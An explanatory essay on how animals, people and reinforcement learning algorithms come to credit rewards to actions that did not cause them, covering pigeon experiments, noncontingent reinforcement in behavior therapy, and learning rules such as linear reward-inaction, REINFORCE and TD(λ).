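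Signal detection theory makes this result easier to interpret because it separates two reasons why someone might give a wrong answer. They might have poor discriminability, meaning they can't tell the two cases apart, or a bias, meaning they need less evidence for one answer than for the other. A radiologist who reports too many tumors, for instance, might have poor eyesight or might reasonably prefer a false alarm to a missed cancer.

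Gomes-Ng and colleagues use these two measures in their version of Killeen's experiment, with logarithms to base 10:

discriminability = ½ log [(correct ÷ wrong after own pecks) × (correct ÷ wrong after computer changes)]

bias = ½ log [("I did it" ÷ "I didn't" after own pecks) × ("I did it" ÷ "I didn't" after computer changes)]

A discriminability of zero means the bird is guessing, and a positive bias means it favors the answer "I did it". The table applies the formulas to three hypothetical birds that each judged 100 changes of either kind.

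| Hypothetical bird | Own changes it claims | Computer changes it claims | Discriminability | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminates well, no bias | 80 | 20 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Discriminates well, favors "I did it" | 90 | 36 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Discriminates less well, no bias | 64 | 36 | 0.25 | 0 |

The second and third birds both treat 36 of the computer's changes as their own, but they have different problems, which a count of these errors alone would not show. The second bird can tell its own changes from the computer's as well as the first bird can. It is just more willing to claim a change when in doubt.

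A pigeon can get more food by claiming that it caused an event, even when it probably didn't. Suppose the lights change just after a peck, and the bird's evidence makes it 40 percent likely that the peck was responsible. If a correct "I did it" earns four seconds at the grain and a correct "I didn't" earns two, answering "I did it" earns an average of 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 seconds, while answering "I didn't" earns 0.6 × 2 = 1.2.

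Killeen wrote that superstition had seemed to imply "a gross breakdown in an organism's ability to detect causality". His pigeons had no such breakdown, since most of their answers were correct, and they more readily answered that they had caused an event when the rewards favored that answer. He argued that a standard that changes with the rewards is more adaptive than a fixed one.

Part of this may simply reflect pigeons' general preference for a key that yields more food, whatever the keys are supposed to mean. This preference would matter most when the bird was unsure which answer was right, which fits what Killeen found. The experiment shows that pigeons can take credit for an event even though they are able to tell who caused it. It doesn't show that they weigh the consequences of different mistakes about causes.

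Valente varied the evidence rather than the payoff. He gave seven pigeons much the same task but put a delay of up to four seconds between a successful peck and the change it caused. Either the bird or the computer could now have caused a change that came soon after a peck, and only a gap longer than the delay showed that the computer was responsible. Each bird seemed to have a cutoff, attributing most changes that came sooner after its last peck to itself and most later ones to the computer. Birds that adjusted their cutoffs more as the delay changed got more answers right overall. They also sometimes answered against their own cutoffs, and Valente thought this inconsistency helped them keep track of the changed conditions. That would fit Abbott and Sherratt's point about experimenting, but with seven birds it is only suggestive.

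### Does it matter that the event was a light?

Skinner's pigeons were given food, whereas Killeen's judged a change of lights. In 1984, Killeen and J. P. Smith found that pigeons judged less accurately after food than after a brief flash of the hopper light, and that their accuracy fell as meals got longer. Gomes-Ng and colleagues compared three events: a light going off, three seconds of food and three seconds of darkness. Their pigeons were most accurate after the light went off, less accurate after darkness and close to chance after food. Extra training in which only the correct answer key was lit didn't reliably improve their accuracy.

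Poor accuracy after food doesn't establish the older view that pigeons become superstitious because they can't tell what they caused, since the bird answered after it had finished eating. Killeen and Smith thought that food disrupts the bird's memory of what came before it. Gomes-Ng and colleagues suggest that a pigeon may normally remember its answer by turning toward the correct key, which it can't keep doing with its head in the hopper. In either case, the pigeon could have known what produced the food when the food arrived. Still, a pigeon that forgets a connection within seconds might have trouble learning from it.

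Gomes-Ng and colleagues found that their pigeons had no general bias toward reporting that they had caused an event. They consider this somewhat inconsistent with the idea that animals have evolved a tendency to assume that their own behavior causes events. The result counts against a fixed tendency, at least in pigeons with this much training. But events the birds caused were as common as events they didn't, and the procedure kept the rewards for the two correct answers about equal. Neither mistake was worse than the other, so an animal with a flexible standard should also have shown no bias.

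People did show a bias in a similar task. In *When is a causal illusion an illusion?*, Gomes-Ng, Cowie and Elliffe (2024) asked 371 students to click on a yellow circle. After one to three seconds, the students gained 10 points, lost 10 points or saw no change. A click triggered half of these events, and the rest happened whether or not the student clicked. The students then reported whether they had caused the event, earning 10 points for a correct answer and losing 10 for a wrong one. By the second half of the session they were right about 80 percent of the time, but they tended to say they had caused the event, especially after gaining points.

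The payoffs were equal here too, so the preference might reflect a general readiness to claim credit. However, a student who answered as well as possible would also show some bias. The students clicked about twice a second, so by chance some of the computer's events must have come almost immediately after a click. Events that close to a click are more often the student's own, so a student who claims all of them will earn the most points. That student will correctly claim nearly every event they caused and wrongly claim a few they didn't, which the formula counts as bias. This might also explain why the more accurate students were more biased. It doesn't explain why the bias was strongest after gains, because the timing was the same for gains and losses.

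Gomes-Ng and colleagues cite a 2005 study by José Perales and colleagues in which participants reported a causal relation more often when correctly reporting one earned more points. They also cite work by Lorraine Allan and colleagues in which people judged whether a chemical helped bacteria survive. When survival was more common, people were more willing to say that the chemical worked, but they were no worse at telling effective chemicals from ineffective ones. Frequent outcomes may therefore produce at least some causal illusions by leading people to accept weaker evidence.

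### A sensible policy or a false belief?

The inequality gives the condition under which the mouse should act, but meeting it doesn't require the mouse to believe a cat is there. The mouse can dive at every rustle while correctly estimating that the chance of a cat is 2 percent. A mouse that was certain of a cat each time would dive just as often, so we can't tell from behavior alone whether a mouse is making a good bet or acting on a false belief.

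Raising the cost of a ritual could distinguish people who are certain it works from people who only think it might. Suppose a successful ritual is worth $20. Someone who gives it a 10 percent chance of working should stop when the cost rises above $2, while someone certain that it works should continue until the cost approaches $20. Langer's lottery players who turned down a ticket with better odds also gave up expected winnings, though perhaps for other reasons.

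The distinction also affects how to interpret the experiment in which people gave a useless drug more often, and believed in it more, when it had no side effects. The threshold explains why they gave the harmless drug more often, since trying it did less harm, but it doesn't justify their stronger belief that the drug worked. A learner who followed the rule perfectly would use the harmless drug often and remain doubtful about it. Through the action-density effect, a sensible policy of giving the drug often may lead to the false belief that it works.

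Killeen later allowed for both kinds of mistake. ASU News' *'Very superstitious'* reports that he concluded insufficient data or "prior beliefs" could lead birds to the wrong conclusions. An animal with too little data can make a mistake even if its standard of evidence is right.

### What would show that the errors are adaptive?

A model can show that natural selection would favor a learning rule without showing that animals use it. In *Evolution of the obvious*, a blog post about Foster and Kokko's paper, Menon doubts that superstition needs an evolutionary explanation. Beginners are clumsy with an axe, and nobody thinks their clumsiness evolved. This objection is less damaging to the claim that superstition is a by-product of a learning rule, because only the rule has to have evolved. But a biologist who makes that claim needs evidence for the rule besides the errors it is supposed to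 explain.

One kind of evidence would be errors that change with their consequences in the predicted direction and by roughly the predicted amount. In Killeen's experiment the errors changed in the predicted direction, though the birds may simply have preferred the key with the larger reward. The result doesn't show that natural selection set the standard, because the birds had learned the rewards during the experiment, and an animal that merely repeats whatever has brought good rewards would also change its answers.

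Stronger evidence would come from animals that had not yet learned the payoffs. If a species has long lived where missing a signal is fatal, its inexperienced members should respond to weaker evidence of danger than those of a related species with fewer predators. They shouldn't respond to equally weak evidence when the possible benefit is small and the action takes a lot of effort. The difference would also have to be heritable, and the animals that respond to weaker evidence would have to leave more surviving offspring in the dangerous environment. The experiments with keys and points did not measure any of this.

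Timberlake and Lucas's pigeons approached the hopper wall even when this canceled their next meal, so we shouldn't assume that an odd response must be a good bet. The threshold could explain this behavior if searching near food usually produces food in the wild. But that explanation depends on what the pigeons' ancestors encountered, and it would fit equally well if the birds had stopped at once. To test it, researchers would have to estimate how often such movements produce food in the wild, then use that estimate to predict how many lost meals a pigeon should tolerate before it stops.

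## Can free rewards accidentally maintain problem behavior in treatment?

Behavior therapists also deliver rewards by the clock, but to reduce a behavior. The treatment, called noncontingent reinforcement, is common for people with intellectual or developmental disabilities who attack others or injure themselves. The therapist finds out what the person gets from the behavior, such as attention, a favorite object or a break from work, then provides it on a timer instead.

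Van Camp, Lerman and colleagues (2000) treated a 13-year-old boy they call Roger, who hit, kicked and pinched (*Variable-Time Reinforcement Schedules in the Treatment of Socially Maintained Problem Behavior*). To find out what he gained from aggression, they first ran sessions in which each aggressive act brought 20 seconds of attention, a 20-second break from tasks, or 20 seconds with a dish scrubber he liked, depending on the session. He was consistently aggressive only when aggression brought the scrubber. During treatment he got the scrubber on a timer, and aggression no longer produced it.

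### Why free rewards should help

The timer breaks the contingency, because hitting no longer changes Roger's chance of getting the scrubber. It also lowers his motivation to hit, since he already gets the scrubber often.

Researchers have tried to separate these effects by stopping all rewards right after a treatment session. If the behavior returns, the free rewards had probably only removed the motive for it. If it stays low, the person may have learned that the behavior no longer brings rewards. *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules* reports that the behavior returns in some people and stays low in others.

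Neither effect can fully explain an experiment by Lomas and colleagues that the same review describes. Three boys with developmental disabilities had learned that problem behavior got them out of tasks. It still earned them a 20-second break, but a therapist also began giving them a favorite food and brief praise every 15 seconds. Their problem behavior fell and they cooperated more, even though the free rewards were not the breaks they had been working for. The review suggests that food prompts other activities, which leave less time for problem behavior.

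The treatment generally works. A meta-analysis of single-case studies found a large average reduction in problem behavior (*d* = −1.58). Vollmer, Progar and colleagues (1998) reported from a comparison in three people that free rewards can also reduce the side effects of simply stopping a reward (*Fixed-time schedules attenuate extinction-induced phenomena in the treatment of severe aberrant behavior*).

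### How often would a reward follow the behavior by chance?

A timer delivers rewards regardless of what the person is doing, so a reward will sometimes come just after a punch. One behavior analyst recalled a colleague saying after a 1997 conference session that the approach was unrealistic, presumably because it was bound to reinforce the problem behavior.

The size of the risk depends on how often the person responds. If responses occur at random, *r* times a minute on average, the probability that at least one falls in the last *w* seconds before a delivery is

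P = 1 − e^(−*rw*/60)

The table uses a 10-second window and two rates from Van Camp and colleagues' tests. Roger averaged 0.5 aggressive acts a minute when aggression brought him the scrubber. Rachel, a 21-year-old woman who hit others and herself, averaged 3.5 a minute when hitting brought her toys.

| Responses per minute | Deliveries that follow a response within 10 seconds | Pairings in 10 minutes, delivery every 20 seconds | Delivery every minute | Delivery every 5 minutes |
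|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8% | 2.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 3.5 | 44% | 13.3 | 4.4 | 0.9 |

When a reward comes every minute, a response at a random moment has a one in six chance of falling within 10 seconds of the next reward. That chance is much lower than before treatment, when every response produced a reward, but pigeons have kept pecking for far rarer rewards.

The calculation assumes that responses are independent of the timer and of each other, and either assumption may be wrong. Someone who can tell roughly when the toy is due may become more agitated as the time approaches, which would produce more pairings than the table shows. If hits come in bursts, fewer deliveries will follow a hit, but each of those will follow several hits. People also seldom hit to get an object they are already holding. If Rachel had her toys for 20 seconds of every minute and hit only during the other 40,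 a quarter of her hits would fall in the last 10 seconds, rather than a sixth.

### The magazine case

The best-known suspected case is reported in *Negative side effects of noncontingent reinforcement* (Vollmer, Ringdahl and colleagues, 1997), which describes the treatment of a person whose severe aggression had been getting them magazines. Aggression fell to zero when magazines were available all the time, but it returned when the researchers switched to delivering them once a minute.

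The aggression often occurred in the 10 seconds before a magazine delivery, so the researchers changed the procedure so that aggression just before a scheduled delivery delayed it. Aggression declined, and they concluded that accidental reinforcement had been maintaining it.

Their explanation is plausible, but each piece of evidence for it could have another cause. The person now had to wait for magazines that had always been available, which could have restored the motive for aggression. The treatment also produced an extinction burst, a temporary increase in a behavior when its usual reward stops. *Prevalence of the extinction burst and its attenuation during treatment* (1995) reported such bursts in 24 percent of 113 data sets. But a burst should pass without any change in procedure, so it doesn't explain persistent aggression well.

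The timing is hard to interpret without a comparison. On a one-minute schedule, between a sixth and a quarter of aggressive acts could fall in those 10 seconds by chance, depending on how long each turn with the magazines lasted. A larger share would show that aggression and deliveries were related, but the cause could be impatience toward the end of the wait rather than accidental reinforcement.

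The successful change in procedure has the same weakness as the changeover delay in Catania and Cutts's button experiment. Hitting at the wrong moment now kept the magazines away, and that penalty alone might have reduced the aggression.

### How common is it?

*Noncontingent reinforcement for the treatment of severe problem behavior*, by Phillips and colleagues, covers 27 consecutive applications of the treatment, successful or not, in people aged 5 to 33. This makes it more useful for judging how often the treatment fails than case reports of surprising failures, which can't show that. The treatment was generally effective when other people's responses had maintained the behavior, but behavior that was rewarding in itself often needed additional treatment. Phillips and colleagues noted that researchers had rarely reported accidental reinforcement, and that the reported cases reversed quickly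 once delivery was suspended whenever problem behavior had occurred in the last few seconds.

Rey and colleagues looked for the effect directly in college students doing a laboratory task. In one experiment, three of nine students temporarily made an alternative response more often while rewards came at irregular times, but the increase did not recur when the researchers repeated the condition with the same students. Overall, rewards were less likely after that response than at other times.

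Ingvarsson and Fernandez conclude from this and similar work that accidental reinforcement is rare and short-lived in treatment. They also know of no applied study in which someone developed a new ritual during treatment, but this finding is weaker than the first because researchers have usually recorded only the problem behavior and a few alternatives, such as cooperating with instructions. They would not have recorded a harmless habit such as tapping the table before each reward.

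Responses sometimes continue after rewards become free, as trained pecking sometimes does in pigeons. Ringdahl, Vollmer and colleagues rewarded an arbitrary response and then made the rewards free in *Fixed-time schedule effects as a function of baseline reinforcement rate* (2001). Responding fell less when the free rewards came at about the same rate as the earned ones had. The person may take longer to notice the change when the rates are similar.

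*An Evaluation of the Effects of Fixed-Time Schedules on Response Maintenance* (Payne, 2013) summarizes two other experiments, which suggest that the number of chance pairings is not enough to predict whether responding persists. Dozier and colleagues gave free rewards at the same intervals as earlier earned ones, at half those intervals or at double. Responding persisted when the intervals were the same or doubled, but not when they were halved. At any given rate of responding, the halved intervals produce the most chance pairings, so by Skinner's account they should have maintained responding best. Carr and colleagues varied the amount of free food. Large portions suppressed responding most, while small ones left it near its original level.

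Both results make sense if plentiful rewards remove the reason to respond. Accidental reinforcement could have contributed when rewards were small or infrequent, because the person would still have wanted more.

### What therapists do about it

The most direct safeguard is to hold back a reward that would arrive just after the problem behavior. *A Retrospective Consecutive Controlled Case Series Analysis of the Assessment and Treatment* describes seven treatments for children with autism who ran or wandered off. In all seven, the therapists delayed a free reward by five seconds if the child had just run or wandered off. In one, free rewards alone did not reduce the behavior enough, so the therapists added hand holding. The series can't show whether the delay was necessary because every treatment used it.

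At Rachel's rate of 3.5 responses a minute, canceling every reward due within 10 seconds of a response, instead of delaying it, would remove 44 percent of her free rewards. She would get the fewest when she was hitting the most, and the treatment would lose much of its effect on her motivation. A short delay avoids most of this problem. But if a reward can strengthen behavior from half a minute earlier, as some researchers believe happens with drinking in rats, a five-second delay may be too short to prevent accidental reinforcement.

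Therapists also start with frequent rewards, which Hagopian and colleagues found in 1994 to be more effective than infrequent ones. In the table, frequent deliveries produce the most pairings, but only if the response rate stays the same. Rachel began treatment with her toys available for the whole session, so she had little reason to hit, and no toy delivery could follow a hit. Van Camp and colleagues then removed the toys for part of each minute and gradually lengthened the wait to an average of five minutes. They lengthened it only after problem behavior had been at least 80 percent below its original level for two sessions in a row.

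For Roger, they set the first intervals at 14 and 22 seconds, the average times he had waited before becoming aggressive with each of two therapists. They then adjusted the intervals by recording the time until his first aggressive act in each wait, or twice the length of the wait if he wasn't aggressive. The average of these times over the last three sessions became the next interval, so calm sessions lengthened it and early aggression shortened it. This makes the scrubber more likely to arrive before aggression starts, which makes accidental pairings less likely.

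The magazine case shows why treatment needs monitoring at longer intervals. While aggression was at zero, no delivery could follow it and accidentally reinforce it. That risk arose only when the magazines became less available and the aggression returned.

Irregular timing might help by making the next reward harder to anticipate. Van Camp and colleagues compared fixed and variable intervals in Roger and Rachel and found that both reduced problem behavior. With only two participants, they couldn't establish that either was better at preventing accidental reinforcement. Variable intervals are more practical, because a busy parent or teacher can rarely deliver rewards exactly on time.

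A third safeguard is to reward a different way of asking, such as handing over a card. The person then has another way to get the reward when the free ones become less frequent. Marcus and Vollmer (1996) found that this can work even while the same reward is available free. But Goh and colleagues (2000) found that two people who injured themselves did not learn the alternative until the free rewards came more than one minute apart for one person and two minutes for the other. Frequent free rewards that suppress problem behavior can therefore also remove the reason to learn a replacement, so a therapist may have to wait until the intervals are longer before teaching it.

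### Finding the cause in one person

Most of this evidence comes from single-case designs, which compare one person's behavior under different conditions. Rachel, for example, had no treatment, then variable free rewards, then no treatment again, then fixed free rewards. If problem behavior falls whenever treatment starts and rises whenever it stops, the treatment is very probably responsible. This pattern can be convincing even with only one person, but it doesn't show which part of the treatment mattered, because changing the schedule alters how many rewards the person gets, how long they go without one and how closely the rewards follow the behavior.

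When problem behavior continues despite free rewards, a simpler explanation than accidental reinforcement is that someone is still rewarding it, as when a parent gives in to a tantrum between scheduled deliveries. Psychologists call this incomplete extinction, and in such cases the behavior really does produce the reward. Borrero, Bartels-Meints and colleagues (2011), in *Fixed-time schedule effects in combination with response-dependent schedules*, simulated it with three adults with schizophrenia who did work tasks for rewards. Two of the three worked less when all rewards became free, and two of the three kept working when some rewards were free and others still had to be earned. A therapist can check for incomplete extinction by recording every reward the person gets, not just those delivered on the timer.

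The reward might also act as a signal. If getting the scrubber has long meant that another punch would soon bring it again, a free turn could prompt Roger to hit. Behavior analysts call this a discriminative effect. It should appear soon after a free delivery, even if Roger had been sitting quietly, whereas accidental reinforcement requires the delivery to follow a punch. If free rewards resume after a period with none, and hitting returns after the first delivery but before any reward has followed a punch, the reward is probably acting as a signal, as food seems to have done for Skinner's hopping pigeon.

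Payne tested both explanations in children whose responding continued when tokens became free. He checked for accidental reinforcement by examining how closely tokens followed responses and by adding delays of three and six seconds to the schedule. He checked for signals by testing the therapist, the room and the tokens separately. He concluded that signals were the likely cause for some children. Several children also kept responding on free tokens when the response had never earned any, so persistence doesn't always depend on past rewards.

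Thompson and colleagues found in 2003 that several people kept responding when rewards were free but stopped when rewards came only if they didn't respond. A discriminative effect alone would not easily explain this, because the rewards could still act as a signal. But the second arrangement also rewarded people for not responding, so the result doesn't establish that accidental pairings had kept them responding.

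A therapist with detailed records could check whether problem behavior is more frequent after free rewards that happened to follow it than after other free rewards. This comparison could still mislead, because someone having a bad few minutes is likely to hit both before and after a reward.

Researchers could solve the problem by tossing a coin whenever a response occurred within five seconds of a scheduled delivery. The toss would determine whether they gave the reward at once or waited another 10 seconds. The person would have just responded in both cases, so more responding after the immediate rewards would be good evidence of accidental reinforcement. Deliberately rewarding severe aggression this way would be hard to justify, but researchers could run the test with a harmless response, like the arbitrary one Ringdahl and colleagues used.

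## Can a reinforcement learning algorithm become superstitious?

A researcher can run such a test on a learning algorithm without harming anyone, and if the algorithm is simple enough, a calculation can replace the experiment. Imagine a simulated pigeon that either turns or stands still on each trial. It turns with probability *p*, and this number is its whole policy. Food then arrives with probability *q* whichever it did, so ΔP is zero. The bird adjusts *p* by a simple rule:

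- If it turned and food came, *p* rises by α(1 − *p*).
- If it stood still and food came, *p* falls by α*p*.
- If no food came, *p* stays the same.

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the step size. *When can the two-armed bandit algorithm be trusted?* (Lamberton, Pagès and Tarrès, 2004) traces the rule to the psychologist M. F. Norman and, independently, to the engineers Shapiro and Narendra. Engineers call it linear reward-inaction, because the learner makes no update when there is no reward.

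### Why a useless action can take over

The bird turns and gets food with probability *pq*, and stands still and gets food with probability (1 − *p*)*q*. The expected change in *p* is therefore

*pq* × α(1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)*q* × α*p* = 0

Free food doesn't shift the birds' average behavior in either direction, but it does change each bird's behavior. The table starts with *p* at 0.5 and α at 0.1.

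| Actions just before the first two meals | Chance | *p* afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Turn, turn | 27.5% | 0.595 |
| Turn, stand | 22.5% | 0.495 |
| Stand, turn | 22.5% | 0.505 |
| Stand, stand | 27.5% | 0.405 |

The average of *p* is still exactly 0.5, but the first meal has made the second slightly more likely to follow the same action. This effect grows with more meals. The chance that all ten of the first ten meals follow the same action is about 3.5 percent, compared with 0.2 percent if the bird learned nothing. A bird that happens to turn before all ten ends with a *p* of 0.83.

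Lamberton and colleagues' analysis shows that every bird's *p* eventually approaches either 0 or 1. The product *p*(1 − *p*) measures how undecided a bird is, since it is largest when *p* is 0.5 and zero only when *p* is 0 or 1. Each trial multiplies the average of this product by 1 − *q*α². If food comes on half the trials, that average falls by 0.5 percent per trial and halves about every 138 trials. Since the average of *p* stays at 0.5, half the birds must end up always turning and half always standing still. If they had started with *p* at 0.9, nine out of ten would end up always turning.

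This rule expresses Skinner's feedback loop in algebra, and it does produce lasting rituals that differ between learners. With α at 1, the first response that food follows takes over at once, much as he thought a single delivery might make it do. But the rule also predicts which ritual is likely to win, and real pigeons don't fit that prediction. Even with α at 0.01, Bird 49's 400 or so meals with its head in the hopper opening would raise the probability of that response from 0.5 to 0.99. Pecking took over anyway, though under the rule it would then have had about a 1 percent chance of ever doing so.

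### Adding extinction and forgetting

Skinner also thought that each unrewarded turn weakens the habit, which the linear rule leaves out. Suppose an unrewarded turn lowers *p* by β*p*, and standing still without food raises it by β(1 − *p*). The expected change per trial is then

(1 − *q*)β(1 − 2*p*)

This is negative when *p* is above 0.5 and positive when it is below, so the bird always drifts back toward the middle and no ritual is permanent. With α at 0.1 and food on half the trials, a standard approximation suggests that the bird will be near one extreme more often than near the middle only if β is below about 0.005. A meal therefore has to strengthen a response at least 20 times as much as a missed meal weakens it. If food comes on one trial in five, the ratio has to be about 80. Skinner was right that frequent food should make his loop work better, but it works only if extinction is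 very weak.

Staddon and Zhang (1989), in *Response Selection in Operant Learning*, studied a different model in which learners forget. Each activity has a strength *V*, and the strongest activity is the one the animal performs. Without a reward, each strength changes from one moment to the next by

*V*(next) = *aV* + (1 − *a*)ε

where *a* is the share of the old strength that carries over and ε is a random number between 0 and 1. A reward adds *bV* to the strength of every activity, so the strongest one gains the most. The model has no other way of assigning credit.

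Staddon and Zhang simulated four identical activities, with *a* at 0.9495 and *b* at 0.0495. When a free reward came at every step, one activity usually dominated for between 100 and 1,000 steps before another replaced it. These periods were much shorter when rewards came on half the steps, because chance advantages faded faster. With constant reward, an activity keeps 99.9 percent of its strength at each step, so a chance advantage takes about 700 steps to fall by half, compared with about 26 when half the steps are rewarded. Published demonstrations of superstition have all used intermittent food, so Staddon and Zhang concluded that Skinner's process, at least in their version of it, was probably not responsible for the behavior.

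Staddon and Zhang's model does better with habits that already exist. If *a* is high enough, free rewards can keep a trained response going for longer than no rewards at all. In the model, a response can also fade while it is still being rewarded with food. They gave one activity a strength that faded slowly and three others strengths that faded quickly, then rewarded every occurrence of one of the three. That activity dominated at first, but the slow-fading one gradually accumulated more strength and replaced it. They used this to explain why a raccoon that the Brelands had trained to put a wooden egg on a chute for food began "washing" the egg between its paws instead.

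Pecking might have replaced waiting at the hopper in the same way. But this explains little if the only evidence that pecking fades slowly is that it replaced waiting. The model also has no clock, so it can't predict which activity will come just before food.

### Keeping track of what each action earns

The linear rule keeps no record of how well an action has paid. Another kind of learner stores an estimate *Q* of each action's value and, after each trial, moves the estimate for the action it chose toward the reward *r* it received:

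*Q* ← *Q* + η(*r* − *Q*)

If η is 1 on the first try of an action, 1/2 on the second, 1/3 on the third and so on, *Q* is the average reward for that action so far. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, in *Reinforcement Learning*, give the general conditions for estimates like this to become accurate: the learner has to keep trying every action, and η has to shrink slowly. Under free food, both estimates then approach *q*, and the bird learns that turning is worth as much as standing still.

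A greedy learner always picks the action with the higher estimated reward. Suppose a bird learns this way, using each action's average reward so far as its estimate. Both estimates start at zero and the bird breaks ties at random, so it picks randomly between the two actions until one brings food. That action's average then stays above zero however many failures follow, while the other's stays at zero, so the bird repeats the first rewarded action forever.

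The algorithm's estimate for the ritual is accurate, because food does follow turning with probability *q*. But its estimate for standing still is wrong, and it never tries standing still again. Kaelbling and colleagues describe the neglected action as "starved of data". In the ΔP table, this is the bird whose bottom row is empty. Starting with high estimates helps, because the algorithm then abandons an action only after some poor results, but an unlucky run can still make it abandon a good action permanently. When conditions change, the algorithm can also have the opposite problem and keep choosing an action that no longer works. In the text puzzles of *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), the usual tool stopped working, and whether training shifted to the other tool depended on how often an attempt would use it and succeed.

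Even a learner with good estimates can look superstitious. If it chooses at random on 10 percent of trials and otherwise takes the higher-valued of two actions, it will take that action 95 percent of the time, even when the estimates are 0.501 and 0.499. Kaelbling and colleagues also describe Boltzmann exploration, in which choices depend on the size of the difference. The probability of each action is proportional to e^(*Q*/*T*), where *Q* is its estimated value and *T* is a parameter called the temperature. If the bird's estimates are 0.52 for turning and 0.48 for the alternative, it turns 60 percent of the time when *T* is 0.1 and 98 percent of the time when *T* is 0.01. At the lower temperature, an observer would see a strong ritual, though the bird's estimates are nearly right.

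### What if the ritual costs something?

Suppose turning sometimes makes the bird late for the hopper, so that it eats on 45 percent of trials when it turns and 50 percent when it stands still. A bird that turns now misses one in ten of the meals it would have got by standing still. Each learner starts with no preference, and the figures for the linear rule in this case are approximate.

| Learner | Ends up always turning if turning costs nothing | If turning costs one meal in ten |
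|---|---|---|
| Linear rule, α = 0.1 | 50% | 26% |
| Linear rule, α = 0.01 | 50% | Under 0.01% |
| Greedy, estimates start at zero | 50% | 47% |
| Keeps exploring, with shrinking steps | 0% | 0% |

The cost pushes the linear rule toward standing still, but with large steps a few lucky turns can outweigh it. *Convergence in Models with Bounded Expected Relative Hazard Rates* (2012) uses the same rule to show that a learner can choose the worse of two options forever. Each reward makes the learner more likely to choose the same option again, so an unbroken run always has some chance of never ending. Lamberton and colleagues proved that this chance shrinks toward zero as α does, though it stays above zero for any constant α.

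The drawback of small steps is slow learning. With α at 0.01, *p* would take roughly 6,000 trials to fall from 0.5 to 0.05 along its average path, ten times as many as with α at 0.1. A compromise is to start with large steps and shrink them. Lamberton and colleagues showed that the linear rule always ends up with the better action if the step on trial *n* is 1/(*n* + 1).

When the two actions are equally good, the same shrinking steps leave the bird with a random partial preference. Lamberton and colleagues compare this to an urn that starts with one red and one black ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball and puts it back with another of the same color. The proportion of black balls eventually settles, with equal likelihood, anywhere between 0 and 1. A bird that learned this way might turn on 30 percent of trials for the rest of its life only because of its early luck.

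The disadvantage of turning hardly helps the greedy learner avoid it, because that learner sticks with the first action that brings food. The learner that keeps exploring will eventually find the difference, but it needs about 800 trials of each action to distinguish a gap of five percentage points clearly from chance. A pigeon that keeps a disadvantageous ritual for a few hundred trials could therefore still be learning sensibly, although this explanation is much less plausible after 50 sessions.

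### Which of ten choices earned the reward?

Most tasks involve a series of actions with a reward near the end. Kaelbling and colleagues explain that the simplest approach is to wait for the outcome and, if it is good, reward every action taken along the way.

In a modified version of the toy world from Pignatelli and colleagues' survey, a learner follows a path of ten left-or-right choices, and only the first determines whether it reaches food. If a success strengthens all ten choices by the linear rule, the other nine are reinforced without affecting the outcome, as the pigeon's turning was, and each will drift to "always left" or "always right". Learners that all solve the task could therefore end up with any of 512 equally good routines.

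A baseline reduces this problem. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) introduced REINFORCE, a class of methods that adjust a policy in the direction that increases expected reward. The learner multiplies each adjustment by *r* − *b*, the difference between the reward and a baseline *b*, such as the average reward so far. Linear reward-inaction, which Williams notes is a special case, amounts to setting *b* at zero, so every reward makes the action that preceded it more likely.

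Suppose *b* equals *q*, the true average. A rewarded turn now strengthens turning by less than before, and an unrewarded turn weakens it. The expected change is still zero, so the learner still gets no signal that the action is useless, but the random movement is smaller. The average squared step falls to 1 − *q* times its former size. If food comes 90 percent of the time, chance preferences build up about ten times more slowly, but if it comes 10 percent of the time, the baseline makes almost no difference.

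On the ten-choice path, a baseline matters most once the learner has mastered the first choice and nearly always succeeds. Without one, every success keeps reinforcing whatever the learner did at the nine irrelevant choices. With one, the reward for success is no more than expected, so the learner's preferences at those nine choices stop changing, and it keeps any it had already formed.

### Fading credit and better comparisons

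An eligibility trace gives more credit to what happened recently. In the method called TD(λ), which Kaelbling and colleagues describe, the learner estimates the value *V* of each situation and updates its estimates by

*V*(*u*) ← *V*(*u*) + α(*r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*))*e*(*u*)

Here *s* is the situation the learner has just left, *s*′ is the one it has entered, and γ discounts future reward. The trace *e*(*u*) is large if the learner was in situation *u* recently, and it fades with time. It works much like the delay gradient that Killeen and Pellón proposed for drinking in rats.

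The trace gives more credit to recent events because they are often the most likely causes. On the ten-choice path, however, only the first choice affects the outcome. If credit fades by 20 percent per step, that choice gets only 13 percent as much credit as the last.

The middle expression in the formula, which compares the value of the new situation with that of the old one, is more useful here. After a correct first choice, the learner is certain to get food, so every later point on the path is worth the same (ignoring the discount). The difference in value before and after a later choice is therefore zero, and that choice gets no credit. But this works only once the value estimates are accurate. At the start they are all zero, so the food is unpredicted and the last choice gets credit for it, which is the same problem the pigeon had when it was new to its cage.

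A counterfactual comparison compares what happened with what would have happened if the learner had done something else at that moment and everything else had stayed the same. In a simulation, a programmer can make this comparison by returning to the same point, with the same random numbers, and changing only one action. A pigeon fed on a timer would have received the food whatever it did. Turning therefore gets exactly zero credit on every trial, with no chance variation that could develop into a ritual.

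Outside a simulation, a learner can't replay a past moment to see what would have happened if it had acted differently. Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish this counterfactual question from an intervention, in which the learner changes its behavior and sees what happens next. A learner can collect data by intervening, but counterfactual data are generally impossible to get, so it has to infer the answer from a causal model. If it built that model from misleading experience, the answer may be wrong.

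### Bad luck and misleading training

A learning algorithm that picks up a superstition by coincidence will correct it with more experience, provided it keeps trying the alternatives and makes smaller and smaller updates. Programmers can also average over more experience before each change to the policy. Averaging over 100 independent games instead of one makes the typical chance error ten times smaller. *Reinforcement Learning Agents for Ubisoft's Roller Champions* (2020) describes game-playing agents that shared a reward with their whole team and lost points when the other team scored. An agent could therefore gain or lose points through events it had nothing to do with, so the developers increased the batch size, the amount of experience used for each update, to prevent superstition.

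Larger batches don't help if something irrelevant accompanies the reward throughout training. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) mentions the video game CoinRun, in which the coin is always on the right. An agent can learn to run to the right instead of getting the coin. Both habits earn the same reward in every level, so training on more of these levels would not correct the mistake.

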